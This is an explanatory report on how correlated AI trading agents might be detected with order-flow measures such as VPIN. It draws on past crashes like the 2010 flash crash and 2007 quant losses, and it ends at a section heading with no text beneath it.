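# Detecting When Many AI Agents Act in Lockstep: Order Flow Measures, Flash Crashes and Shared Models

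## What it means for AI agents to act in lockstep

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal by taking actions and using the results to choose the next one. Most agents today run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. The model does the reasoning, and the software around it adds memory, instructions and tools, such as a web browser or a connection to a stockbroker. Because a few companies make the leading models, thousands of agents with different owners and instructions may run on the same one. Many also draw on the same news feeds and data services.

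AI agents act in lockstep when many of them take the same action at nearly the same time, whatever the cause. They may have copied one another, or they may have had no contact and used the same model or reacted to the same headline.

Most research relevant to lockstep behavior comes from financial markets, where exchanges record every trade and economists have long measured how one-sided trading is. One such measure, VPIN, tracks how far recent trading has leaned towards buying or selling. Its inventors wanted to detect traders with private information. It is an open question whether VPIN can also detect agents that decide alike, and the question has practical importance because such agents now trade with real money.

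### Orders, market makers and one-sided flow

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. Some orders name a price and wait in the exchange's order book until somebody accepts it, while others start a trade immediately by taking the best available price. Order flow is the stream of buy and sell orders reaching a market, and analysts measure it by whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. If buyers start trades in 600 shares and sellers start trades in 400, the imbalance is 200 out of 1,000, or 20% towards buying.

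A market maker trades with people who want to buy or sell immediately. Suppose it offers to buy a share at $99.95 and to sell it at $100.05. As long as buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers, it earns five cents a share from each of them and ends the day holding about what it started with. But suppose some buyers know that the share is worth $101. Every share they buy at $100.05 costs the market maker 95 cents, as much as it earns on nineteen shares in ordinary trading.

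The classic theories of trading start from this problem, which economists call adverse selection. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) summarises two models from 1985. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a dealer knows that some customers are better informed but not which ones, so it sets a gap between its buying and selling prices to cover its losses to them. In Kyle's model, an informed trader hides among uninformed ones, and the market maker sets its price from the total order flow, which is all it can see.

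Kyle's assumption matters for AI agents because a market maker that sees only total orders has to treat a run of buying as a possible sign that the buyers have information, even when they have none. The run also exposes the market maker to losses whether or not the buyers are informed. After selling 500 more shares than it has bought, it loses $500 for each dollar the price rises. It can protect itself by moving its prices, widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, or offering fewer shares. It can also stop quoting, and then the next order for immediate execution moves the price much further.

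### How far agents already trade

Aldridge counts agents that run on language models as the third wave of automation in markets, after electronic order books and high-frequency trading. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, say these agents differ from older trading programs because they can interpret ordinary language, so a news story or a customer's casual instruction can set off a trade.

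The best public numbers come from Robinhood, an American broker for private investors, which began letting customers connect their own agents to dedicated accounts in May 2026. The Information reported more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers in total. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported over 150,000 and announced agents inside its own app for customers who have never set one up.

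The company also said that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described these uses as transactions, but a tool use can be as simple as looking up a price. That is about 200 uses a day per account, which suggests that most are lookups rather than trades.

The sums are still small. According to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, agentic accounts held over $250 million of the platform's nearly $400 billion, or roughly one dollar in 1,600. The average was less than $2,000 per agent.

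For lockstep, the product's design matters more than its current size. In the demonstration that Roberts saw, customers chose from three models, two by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, and Robinhood made the cheapest one free until the end of the year. It also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock, such as checking the market every morning. Agents that use the same few models, see similar data and act at the same times are much of the way to acting in lockstep. However, customers must approve each trade by hand unless they switch that setting off, and this will spread out the orders because people respond at different times.

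Firms other than Robinhood also let customers connect agents, and Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase among them. Academic designs, which Wang and Saxena say builders copy, have even more in common. Of the 15 they examined, 12 run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family, 14 use news and all 15 use past prices. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England publicly warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also report that in June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated trading by AI agents.

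### Why a thousand agents can count as three

Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share with equal probability. If they decide independently, their choices mostly cancel. The gap between purchases and sales is typically about 32 shares (one standard deviation, the square root of 1,000), or 3% of the total.

Correlation undoes the cancelling. Let N be the number of agents, σ² the variance of each agent's action, and ρ the correlation between the actions of any two agents. A ρ of 0 means that one agent's choice gives no clue to another's, and a ρ of 1 means that they always match. The variance of a sum adds up every agent's own variance and the covariance of every pair. That makes N terms of σ² and N(N−1) terms of ρσ². Turning the sum into an average divides the variance by N²:

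Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as agents join, but the second does not contain N. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call the second part a floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, because adding agents cannot average it away.

The same result gives a more intuitive number. A group of n independent agents would have an average with variance σ²/n. Setting that equal to the variance above and solving for n gives the effective number of agents:

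Effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where the same problem arises with people. Neighbours resemble one another, so a thousand interviews from a few neighbourhoods carry less information than a thousand from across the country.

If 1,000 agents have a correlation of 0.3, they vary together like about 3.3 independent agents, because 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 300.7 ≈ 3.3. If each agent trades one share, the correlation raises the typical gap between their purchases and sales from 32 shares to 548, more than half of everything they trade.

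Adding more agents would hardly change the effective number. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) notes that it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.33 in this example. The table shows the effective number for several populations, the largest of which is the size of Robinhood's in September.

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
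| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 150,000 | 99.9 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The first column matters most. Nobody comparing two agents would notice a correlation of 0.01, but it makes the average of 150,000 agents vary as much as the average of 100 independent agents.

The ceiling also appears in experiments. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of one small model bet on the answers to questions in a simulated market. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.7, and the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 whether 5 or 40 copies took part.

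The term "effective number" is used for more than one quantity. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) warns of a version computed from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which equals N/(1 + (N−1)ρ²) when all pairs are equally correlated. For the thousand agents above, this version gives 11 instead of 3.3.

A deeper limitation is that populations with the same effective number can behave very differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers agents that all copy one common choice with probability ρ and otherwise choose independently. With ρ at 0.3, a thousand such agents would all do the same thing 30% of the time and largely cancel out the rest of the time. Agents could instead share a chance of buying that drifts up and down, as it would with a shared mood. If that chance follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, and ρ is again 0.3, more than 95%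 of the agents act on the same side only about 7% of the time. Both populations have an effective number of about 3.3, but the first is unanimous or nearly so several times as often as the second.

The formula also describes only variation around the average, not the average itself. That omission is serious if models share a constant leaning, and there is some evidence that they do. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three gave a Buy or a Sell for the same stock, they all chose Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Zhang computes an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

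But errors are different from actions. Two models that both recommend the same stock will be right or wrong together whatever the stock does, so the 0.96 is largely a result of the models almost always recommending Buy. Agents trading on these recommendations would push the order flow towards buying day after day, and the variance of their average action would be close to zero. A monitor therefore needs to track the average action as well as its variance. Zhang's sample is also narrow, since it consists mostly of technology stocks and excludes cases where a model recommended Hold.

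### When lockstep does harm

Lockstep among agents can be beneficial. If a share worth $120 trades at $100 and a thousand agents buy it, they are acting in lockstep, and their buying moves the price toward its true value. Ross and colleagues call this part of an agent's behaviour corrective, and in their simulations it brought prices closer to true value when the agents had sound information. The rest of an agent's behaviour may come from a trend, a rumour or a quirk of training. When agents share this remainder, it can push the price away from true value and keep it there.

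Lockstep is dangerous when its combined effect is larger than the environment can absorb without harm. Agents that agree on a mistake must also move enough money to have that effect. In the simulated market used by Ross and colleagues, the price moves by the net buying per agent multiplied by a constant for the market's sensitivity. The thousand agents in the example together make a typical net purchase of 548 shares. In a deep market, where the constant might be ten cents, that purchase moves the price by about five cents. In a thin market with a constant of $10, the same purchase moves it by $5.48.

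Price changes are harder to calculate in real markets than in the simulation, because a real market's capacity to absorb orders changes from minute to minute. The simulated market maker always quotes at a fixed spread, but a real one may withdraw as the order flow turns one-sided, so that the same number of shares moves the price more at the end of a run than at the beginning.

On present numbers, Robinhood's agents could all sell at once and barely disturb the most heavily traded American stocks. The same $250 million concentrated in one small company's shares would disturb their price much more, and Wang and Saxena single out thinly traded stocks as ones where even a small group of compromised agents could do damage. A measure of lockstep alone would therefore raise many alarms about harmless trading, so a useful monitor has to compare the agents' combined orders with what the market can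 absorb at that moment.

### A measure built for a different purpose

VPIN was developed to address the problem of informed traders, but it may also help detect AI agents that decide alike. Such agents produce one-sided order flow, which VPIN measures and which hurts market makers whatever its cause. Zhang cites research finding that order flow in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after the public launch of ChatGPT. This is consistent with many people relying on the same model, though other explanations are possible.

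Informed trading and shared decision-making are different. One person with advance news of a takeover can produce a large imbalance alone by splitting a purchase into many small orders. The price then rises and stays up because the news was true. A thousand agents reacting to the same misleading headline can produce an identical imbalance without any real information, and the price will tend to fall back once the error is plain. A pension fund selling its holdings for its own reasons can also produce a similar imbalance until it finishes selling. VPIN uses only the volumes bought and sold, which may be the same in all three cases.

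Agents can also act in lockstep without changing the imbalance. If a hundred agents cancel their buy orders in the same second, no trade occurs and VPIN does not change, but the next seller finds no buyer. Telling such cases apart requires information that VPIN does not use: which accounts sent or cancelled the orders, which models they run on, and how similarly the same agents behave when they cannot see one another.

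## What past crashes say a monitor must see

Investigators have usually needed months, and records that identify every account, to learn whether a crash began with one firm or many. A monitor would have to do this within minutes. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which VPIN's inventors used to argue for their measure.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the SEC wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It begins with E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

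The market was already weak because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund group, which officials later identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same group had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale.

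High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. Their trading also raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

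In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Orders waiting to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

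The fund kept selling until about 2:51. According to the staff report's figures, it sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and about 40,000 in the six minutes after it. The market recovered even though the fund was selling more than twice as fast as during the fall, because buyers had returned. A monitor that tracked only this seller would have given its highest reading during the recovery.

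The fall had meanwhile spread to individual stocks. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. At about 2:45, many firms' automated systems for quoting share prices paused because prices had moved past preset limits. Staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and a significant number withdrew from the market completely.

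Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that firms post because they are required to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

The withdrawal was a clear case of lockstep, since the firms had similar safety rules and saw the same fall in prices. VPIN would not have detected that they stopped quoting, so a monitor would have to track the orders waiting in the book.

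### What the account records added

Exchanges do not publish who is behind each trade. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used confidential records of more than 15,000 accounts that traded E-minis between 3 and 6 May. The paper classed accounts as intermediaries if they traded regularly but kept their holdings small relative to their volume, and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for 34% of volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

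The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. All intermediaries combined never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Anyone with these records could have estimated this limit on holdings before the crash, because it was already visible on 3, 4 and 5 May.

The records would have been less useful for spotting strange behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues compared each second's change in traders' holdings with price changes in that second and the previous twenty. This relationship did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders while the price fell, though it did for the slower intermediaries. The fast traders also crowded onto one side of the market on ordinary days. Just before price rises on 3–5 May, they made 58% of the purchases that used up the last 100 contracts at the old price, compared with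 their usual 34%. A detector therefore needs data from ordinary days for comparison, and even then the busiest traders may look normal during a crash.

### What later studies dispute

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, American authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he did not intend to carry out, a practice called spoofing.

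Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested that allegation with millisecond records of the order book. Sell orders far from the current price did build up in the hour before the crash, as the allegation implied, but such orders had little or no relationship with later price changes. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that Sarao probably did not cause the crash and that the fund's sale, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to his orders, since nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

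Aldrich and colleagues also found a possible cause that the official account had missed. Reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, began to arrive late about when the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. This raises doubt about whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. They call the finding preliminary, because heavy trading could have caused the delay instead of resulting from it. But agents that rely on the same stale data feed will all be wrong in the same direction.

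A third paper, *The Flash Crash* by Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. Without arbitrageurs, the fund could sell only to buyers in the futures market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, the links between markets weakened before the price fell, and the fund sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown. If that is right, price gaps between markets that normally move together would have given some warning.

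### One large seller or many similar ones

A rough calculation from the staff report's figures attributes most of the imbalance to one fund's decision to sell. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, and investors who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The report puts the difference at 30,000. The fund sold 35,000. Without its sales, and with everyone else's trades unchanged, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales, although other investors would have behaved differently in a calmer market.

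This is a problem for using VPIN to detect lockstep. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) reports that VPIN rose in the hours before the crash, while *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2011) puts it at about 0.53 just before the crash, with a record only afterwards. Whichever is right, an alarm that afternoon would have been evidence of one-sided trading, not of many sellers acting alike.

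Some earlier crashes, like the one in 2010, had one main seller. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) studied five crashes for which the amount sold later became public. In October 1929 and October 1987, many sellers acted for the same reason. The other three crashes each had one main seller: the investor George Soros on 22 October 1987, the French bank Société Générale in January 2008 and Waddell & Reed in 2010. Five cases chosen for their data cannot show how common each type is, but an alarm that treated every large imbalance as lockstep would have been wrong about three of them.

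Kyle and Obizhaeva deliberately treat the two types alike. In their formula, the expected fall in price depends on the size of the sale and not on how many sellers were behind it:

Expected fall = 1 − exp[−0.0005 × (V / $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ / 2%)^(4/3) × Q / (0.01V)]

Here Q is the amount sold, V is normal daily trading volume and σ is the usual size of a day's price change, with money in 2005 dollars. Because of the cube root, a sale of, say, 5% of a day's volume moves a busy market further than a quiet one. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated the constants from about 400,000 orders in individual American stocks, so applying them to whole markets is a large extrapolation.

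The formula predicts a fall of 10.8% for Société Générale's sales, close to the actual 9.4%. It predicts far too small a fall when the selling was very fast, giving 6.3% for Soros's orders against an actual 22%, and 0.6% for the 2010 crash against 5.1%. The formula has no term for speed, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that speed made both falls worse. A monitor therefore needs to measure how quickly an order is reaching the market as well as its size.

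One large seller and many similar sellers can move the price by the same amount, but they require different remedies. A regulator can telephone one fund and ask it to slow down. With many sellers, the regulator has to find out what they share, because a rule that is safe when one seller follows it may be unsafe when they all do.

The fund's program, which the *New York Times* reported was supplied by Barclays Capital and widely used, shows how. Suppose k customers had run it at once without knowing about each other, each selling 9% of the previous minute's volume, while other traders exchanged A contracts a minute among themselves. If volume settled at a level V, then V = A + 0.09kV, so V = A / (1 − 0.09k). One customer would raise volume by about 10%, and ten would multiply it by ten. With twelve, volume would keep growing, because each minute's sales would lead to larger sales in the next,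 until the sellers finished or the buyers ran out.

### August 2007: similar portfolios

Between 6 and 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. The losses fell mainly on "market-neutral" funds, which use computer models to choose shares. These funds buy shares they expect to do well and sell short (borrow and sell) an equal value of shares they expect to do badly.

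In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) argue that one or more large funds had to raise cash or reduce their borrowing, perhaps because of losses in unrelated markets. These sales pushed prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which then sold too and caused more losses.

Total order flow would have been a poor way to detect this. Suppose ten funds each own $1 billion of one group of shares and have sold short $1 billion of another. To close their positions, they sell $10 billion of the first group and buy $10 billion of the second. The first group falls and the second rises, so each fund loses on both positions. But the funds' sales and purchases cancel out in the total, and an index that contains both groups may hardly move. A monitor can detect the lockstep only by sorting the trades by kind of share or by fund.

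Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so they imitated them with portfolios built from five well-known rules, such as buying shares that are cheap relative to a company's book value. They then calculated how these portfolios would have performed at five-minute intervals. The results pointed to a steady sell-off from July, a 45-minute burst on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which lost money in the week of 6 August but not before or after. This suggests that firms that normally absorb such sales withdrew some of their capital, starting on 8 August.

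In principle, a monitor could use the same method without account records, by following the returns of a portfolio that many agents probably hold. The evidence that it would have worked in time is weak. Khandani and Lo had hindsight, and they call their account speculative and tentative. They also cite a study by Goldman Sachs's asset managers that found no obvious early warning signs.

The funds' own risk models failed for a related reason. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" (quoted in Khandani and Lo's first paper on the episode, 2007). Taken literally, such moves should essentially never happen. They are much less surprising if many funds own the same shares and have to sell them together. A model based on past prices will not anticipate this if it has never happened before.

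### October 1987: a shared formula

The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 32% in the week to 20 October 1987. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, a formula that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that investors applied such formulas to $60–90 billion of shares, and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling.

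In one simple version, the investor sets a floor and holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the portfolio's value above that floor. With a floor of $80 million and a multiple of three, a $100 million portfolio holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 10%, the portfolio loses $6 million and has $14 million left above the floor. It may now hold only $42 million in shares, so it must sell $12 million of the remaining $54 million. For a multiple m, the required sale is (m − 1) × the original shareholding × the percentage fall.

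If $60 billion of shares had followed that version, a 10% fall would have required sales of $12 billion, more than half of a normal day's trading in S&P 500 futures and New York shares combined. Calculating this required no trade data. According to Kyle and Obizhaeva, traders discussed the danger before the crash, but most economists dismissed it because the likely sales were so small compared with the whole market.

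Portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares over four trading days. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts that sales of this size would lower prices by about 17%, roughly half the actual fall. They suggest that bad economic news and breakdowns in trading between futures and shares may explain the rest. The insurers' common rule was therefore probably a major cause but not the only one. AI agents rarely follow a published formula, so a similar estimate for them would require testing how they respond to falling prices.

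### Shorter episodes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, an American market maker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market over about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. In total order flow, one malfunctioning firm can look like many firms acting together, but account records would immediately show that every order came from the same firm.

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell about 1% within minutes and recovered as soon as the story proved false. In this case, by contrast, account records would have shown many unrelated sellers but not why they sold together. Finding the reason required looking at the news they were reading.

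On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within twelve minutes, and official investigators found no single cause. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the inquiry sorted accounts by the kind of organisation that owned them, whereas their own study sorted accounts by trading behaviour. Neither method would show which AI agents' accounts run on the same model.

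In October 2025, cryptocurrency prices collapsed after President Trump announced new tariffs on China. Within about a day, exchanges had forcibly closed roughly $19 billion of bets that customers had made with borrowed money. Under their rules, the exchanges sold for most of these customers when their collateral ran short, much as brokers had sold out indebted investors in 1929. An agent's owner could therefore be part of a lockstep sale even if the agent did nothing.

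As of early December 2026, no published post-mortem appears to trace a market crash to agents built on language models. Kohli cites the events of 1987, 2007 and 2010 as precedents for such a crash, and his evidence about AI agents comes from simulations. The absence of a case is only mildly reassuring, because such agents are new to the market and still control little money, and public trading records would not show which model had placed an order.

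In the table, the time available runs from the first sign in the market to the worst of the damage, or to the end of the episode if it is unclear when the damage was worst.

| Event | Who acted alike | Common cause | Where it was visible | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Institutions with portfolio insurance | A formula that sells as prices fall | Total flow; the rule was known beforehand | Days |
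| August 2007 | Market-neutral hedge funds | Similar portfolios and forced sales | Participant-level data; largely cancels in total flow | Five days from the first burst of selling |
| January 2008 | Nobody; one bank sold | One trader's hidden positions | Total flow; only participant-level data showed one seller | Up to three days |
| 6 May 2010, futures | Mainly one fund | One sell program | Total flow; only participant-level data showed one seller | 13 minutes |
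| 6 May 2010, single stocks | Firms that quote prices | Similar automatic pauses | Waiting orders, not trades | About four minutes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Nobody; one firm malfunctioned | Faulty software | Total flow; only participant-level data showed one sender | 45 minutes |
| False AP tweet, 2013 | Many unrelated traders | One false report | Total flow; the cause only in the news feed | A few minutes |
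| US Treasuries, 2014 | No group established | None established | Total flow; participant-level data did not settle the cause | 12 minutes |
| Cryptocurrency, October 2025 | Exchanges closing customers' positions | Collateral rules | Total flow; the cause in exchanges' own records | Hours |

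## How to compute VPIN

Seven of the nine episodes in the table above were visible in total order flow, and VPIN condenses that flow into one number between 0 and 1. It is 0 if purchases equalled sales in every recent stretch of trading, and 1 if each stretch was all purchases or all sales. The calculation needs only the time, price and size of each trade. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara give the full procedure in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012). They had applied for a patent on the procedure and disclosed a financial interest.

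### From PIN to VPIN

VPIN is a simplified version of PIN, the "probability of informed trading", a measure that dates from 1996. The model behind PIN divides trading into periods, usually days. In each period there is a probability α that some traders learn news before everyone else. These informed traders all take the same side, buying on good news and selling on bad, and they send μ orders on average. Uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers send ε orders each, whether or not there is news. An average period therefore brings αμ informed orders and 2ε uninformed ones:

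PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

*An Improved Version of the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading (VPIN)* (Ke and Lin, 2015) gives an example in which news arrives in 40% of periods. Informed traders send 200 orders when there is news, and uninformed traders send 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders every period. PIN is then 80/280, or 0.286. If good and bad news are equally likely, the gap between a market maker's opening bid and ask prices should be PIN times the difference between the share's value after good news and after bad. If that difference is $1, the gap should be about 29 cents.

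Nobody can observe α, μ or ε, so economists estimate them from daily counts of purchases and sales. They treat the usual level of trading as uninformed and unusual surges on one side as informed, then use a computer to find the values that best fit the counts. This is difficult in very active markets, and Easley and colleagues wanted a measure that traders could update during the day. In the model, the difference between purchases and sales averages about αμ, because uninformed orders roughly cancel out, and total trading averages αμ + 2ε. Dividing the first average by the second gives an approximate PIN without estimating α, μ or ε.

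The shortcut still assumes that informed traders trade mostly on one side, but it drops the comparison with ordinary trading that helped identify them. It therefore counts every imbalance, including those that arise by chance. Easley and colleagues checked the shortcut with simulated trades and found errors of only about 0.001. However, they set purchases exactly equal to sales in every simulated period without news, which removed the chance imbalances that real trading would contain.

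VPIN also ignores how long trading takes. Ke and Lin point out that 1,000 contracts count the same whether they traded in a minute or an hour, even though faster trading may mean that more informed traders are present. They also show that VPIN and PIN are different probabilities. In their example, VPIN is about 0.2 if news affects 40% of equal-volume stretches, whereas PIN is 0.286 if news affects 40% of days. The two differ because a day with news has twice as many orders as a day without, so it counts twice as much in PIN, while equal-volume stretches all count the same in VPIN. VPIN is therefore safer to read as an average imbalance than as the probability of informed trading.

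### The calculation

1. Cut trading into one-minute bars. For each bar, record the last price and the number of contracts traded.
2. Set a bucket size V of about one fiftieth of average daily volume, and fill buckets with the bars in order. If a bar overfills a bucket, carry the excess into the next one.
3. Split the volume in each bar into buying and selling, using one of the rules described below.
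4. For each bucket, take the difference between buying and selling and ignore its sign.
5. Add up these differences for the last n buckets, usually 50, and divide by the total volume in those buckets:

VPIN = Σ|V_buy − V_sell| / (nV)

Each time a bucket fills, it replaces the oldest one in the sum. Here is an example with five buckets of 1,000 contracts:

| Bucket | Bought | Sold | Signed difference | Unsigned difference |
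|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | +200 | 200 |
| 3 | 350 | 650 | −300 | 300 |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | +600 | 600 |
| 5 | 900 | 100 | +800 | 800 |
| Total | 3,150 | 1,850 | +1,300 | 1,900 |

VPIN is 1,900/5,000, or 0.38. The signed imbalance is 1,300/5,000, or 0.26 towards buying. If the sixth bucket has 450 purchases and 550 sales, its difference of 100 replaces the first bucket's 0, so VPIN rises to 0.40 while the signed imbalance falls to 0.24.

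If a thousand agents all buy during one bucket and all sell during the next, VPIN over the two buckets is 1 but the signed imbalance is 0, so only VPIN shows that they acted in lockstep. But VPIN would also be 1 if they sold during both buckets, which is much more likely to exhaust the buyers. On 6 May 2010, VPIN stayed high while prices fell and while they recovered. Andersen and Bondarenko computed a signed version for the same afternoon, and it showed selling build up from about 1 p.m. New York time until the end of the crash and then reverse. They warn that a signed measure may follow the price so closely that it adds little information beyond the price. A monitor could easily report both VPIN and the signed imbalance.

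### Why buckets hold equal volume

VPIN divides trading into buckets of equal volume, whereas most market statistics cover equal periods of time. Easley and colleagues use volume because they take heavy trading as a sign that news has arrived. News that attracts twice as much trading fills twice as many buckets and so has twice the weight. Using clock time would also give quiet periods too much influence, since ten contracts bought in a minute at midnight would count as a complete imbalance, just like 5,000 bought in a minute at midday.

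At the average rates in Andersen and Bondarenko's data, a bucket of 40,000 E-mini contracts takes about eight minutes to fill during regular hours and two and a half hours overnight. For 6 May 2010, Easley and colleagues obtained 137 VPIN updates instead of the usual 50 or so. When the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning, the last 50 buckets covered almost a full day, but by 12:17 p.m. they covered only half a day. Around the crash, buckets filled in less than a minute.

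Volume buckets also bring price changes closer to a normal distribution, though they remain far from it. Kurtosis is high when extreme values are common and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Easley and colleagues found that it was 34 for E-mini price changes measured over equal time intervals and 21 over equal volumes.

But trading can be heavy without news. In the 2010 crash, high-frequency traders traded enough just before the pause to fill two thirds of a bucket, yet their holdings barely changed. Such trading pushes older buckets out of the average and dilutes the imbalance among other investors. Trading programs, including AI agents, could have the same effect if they mostly trade with one another.

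### Two ways to classify trades

Public data generally do not show whether the buyer or the seller started a trade, so step 3 requires a guess. In their 2011 paper on the flash crash, Easley and colleagues applied the tick rule, which economists normally use on single trades, to whole bars. If the price rose during a bar, all of the bar's volume counts as buying, and if it fell, all of it counts as selling. If it did not change, the bar gets the same label as the one before. An average minute of regular E-mini trading contains about 390 trades, and this rule puts all of them on one side.

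In 2012 they replaced it with bulk volume classification, which divides each bar according to the size of the price change:

Buying = bar volume × Z(price change / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of price changes from one bar to the next, and Z is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the price does not change, half of the volume counts as buying. That share is 84% if the price rises by one standard deviation, 98% if it rises by two, and 16% if it falls by one.

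The table applies both rules to a bucket that Andersen and Bondarenko use to illustrate the tick rule, assuming that σ is one cent and that the bar just before the bucket counted as buying.

| Minute | Contracts | Price change | Bought, by tick rule | Bought, by bulk classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | +1 cent | 200 | 168 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | −1 cent | 0 | 48 |
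| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | −1 cent | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | −1 cent | 500 | 432 |

The tick rule gives an imbalance of 0. Bulk classification gives 432 contracts bought and 568 sold, an imbalance of about 0.14.

Both rules infer buying and selling from prices, not from orders. If good news makes market makers raise their prices before anyone trades, the rules will count the trades that follow mostly as buying, even if buys and sells are equal. Easley and colleagues accept that their method misclassifies some volume, but note that better data on buys and sells can replace it without changing the rest of VPIN. Such data exist for some markets. *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) compared each E-mini trade with the prices on offer just before it and identified which side started more than 99.95% of trades.

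### How the settings change the result

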